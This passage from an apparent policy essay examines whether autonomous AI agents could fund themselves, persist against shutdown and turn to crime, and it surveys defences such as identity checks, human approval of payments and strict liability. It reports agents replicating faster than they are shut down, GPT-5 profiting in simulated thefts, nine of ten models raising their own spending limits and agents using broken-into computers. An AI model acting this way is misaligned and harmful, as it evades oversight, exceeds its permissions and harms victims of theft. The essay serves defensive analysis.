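where E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, such as a week. The costs on the right are for running the model, using outside tools, renting computers and storage, paying transaction fees, and wasted or failed attempts. An agent that meets the condition can pay its own way. It is still easy to stop if it depends on a single host, so to persist it would also have to start new copies faster than others shut them down.

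Qu and colleagues think such agents may be possible in the near term, but they acknowledge that current ones don't reliably earn enough to cover their costs. They cite the best agent's score of 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index. Over long jobs, small early mistakes build up and spoil the result. No good test yet measures both what an agent earns and what it spends.

The anecdotes suggest thin margins. One developer said his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. MiniMax says its cheap M2.5 model costs about a dollar an hour to run, so a week of continuous use would cost $168 and leave $32 for everything else. This is only a rough indication, because the two figures come from different systems and the earnings figure comes from a LinkedIn post. But running costs are falling, and an agent needs only one profitable line of business. Qu and colleagues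 warn that an agent whose goal is revenue may drift into crime if crime pays better. In Anthropic's simulated thefts, GPT-5 made $218 more than it cost to run, before any laundering.

An AI agent that only breaks even can survive, but it isn't powerful. American authorities seized about $15 billion in bitcoin in the Prince Group case, one of the largest sums anyone has linked to a criminal enterprise. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, much of it in AI data centres, according to a count reported by Tom's Hardware. The seized bitcoin was worth about 2 percent of that. An AI that stole as much as the most successful criminals would still own far less compute than the companies it had to hide from.

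An AI might not need to match them, however. At a dollar an hour, $15 billion would keep 1.7 million agents running for a year. These would have to be cheap models, since *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that the most capable ones may need specialised equipment and much more hardware. Anyone selling that much computing power would also want to know who the buyer was, and a data centre is as hard to hide as a scam compound. In the cases published so far, agents used computers that they already had access to or had broken into. They didn't need money to do this, but the owners can take the computers back.

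### Defences

Defenders can do the most where an AI is weaker than a human criminal, especially in proving its identity, receiving money and hiding its records.

**Identity checks.** Arbel and colleagues want the law to tie every action by an AI agent to a person, much as banks have to identify their customers. They propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation", which AI systems would run and identifiable people would own. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court, but its actions would have no legal effect without a digital certificate. They think this would take legislation, because they don't expect enough companies to adopt it voluntarily.

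This would give an AI nearly everything that Reuter's bookmakers lacked, including courts to enforce its contracts and property it could borrow against. It would have less reason to steal, and investigators would know whom to sue. But it could also grow rich lawfully, which is how Patel expects automated companies to gain power. Identity checks also fail when the identity is stolen. Christina Chapman used 68 stolen identities to help North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 companies.

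A spending limit doesn't work if the agent can raise it, as nine of the ten models did in the wallet experiment. Approval has to come from a person, through a system the agent can't access. Marino and Juels suggest testing agents' skill with cryptocurrency before release, adapting banks' fraud detection to spot agents, and building a kill switch into any smart contract an agent creates. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in automated purchases of computing power, and requiring proof at sensitive points that a human is present.

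These measures would also delay honest users, who will greatly outnumber the dangerous agents, just as a cautious help desk turns away mostly genuine colleagues. A company would probably accept the delay for large transfers and big orders of computing power, but not for every small payment.

**Legal responsibility.** Krook would extend strict liability, which needs no proof of intent, to users and hired workers where the risk is common knowledge, and to developers for harm to the public. Developers are the easiest to find and collect from, because few companies train the most capable models and all of them have assets. Strict liability is harder to justify for hired workers. A rule that made them pay for crimes they could not have foreseen would have punished Saunders's wife. Qu and colleagues would let courts freeze an agent's funds while still holding liable the people who enabled the agent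 or profited from it. They oppose full legal personhood for AI systems because people could use it to shift the blame for harm onto software. They also doubt that any law would deter someone who releases an agent anonymously.

Strict liability would also give a developer more reason to read its own logs. Under a negligence rule, a company that finds signs of crime in its tests creates evidence that it could have foreseen the harm, so it has some reason not to look. If it had to pay whether or not it knew, its cheapest course would be to find the problem before it causes harm.
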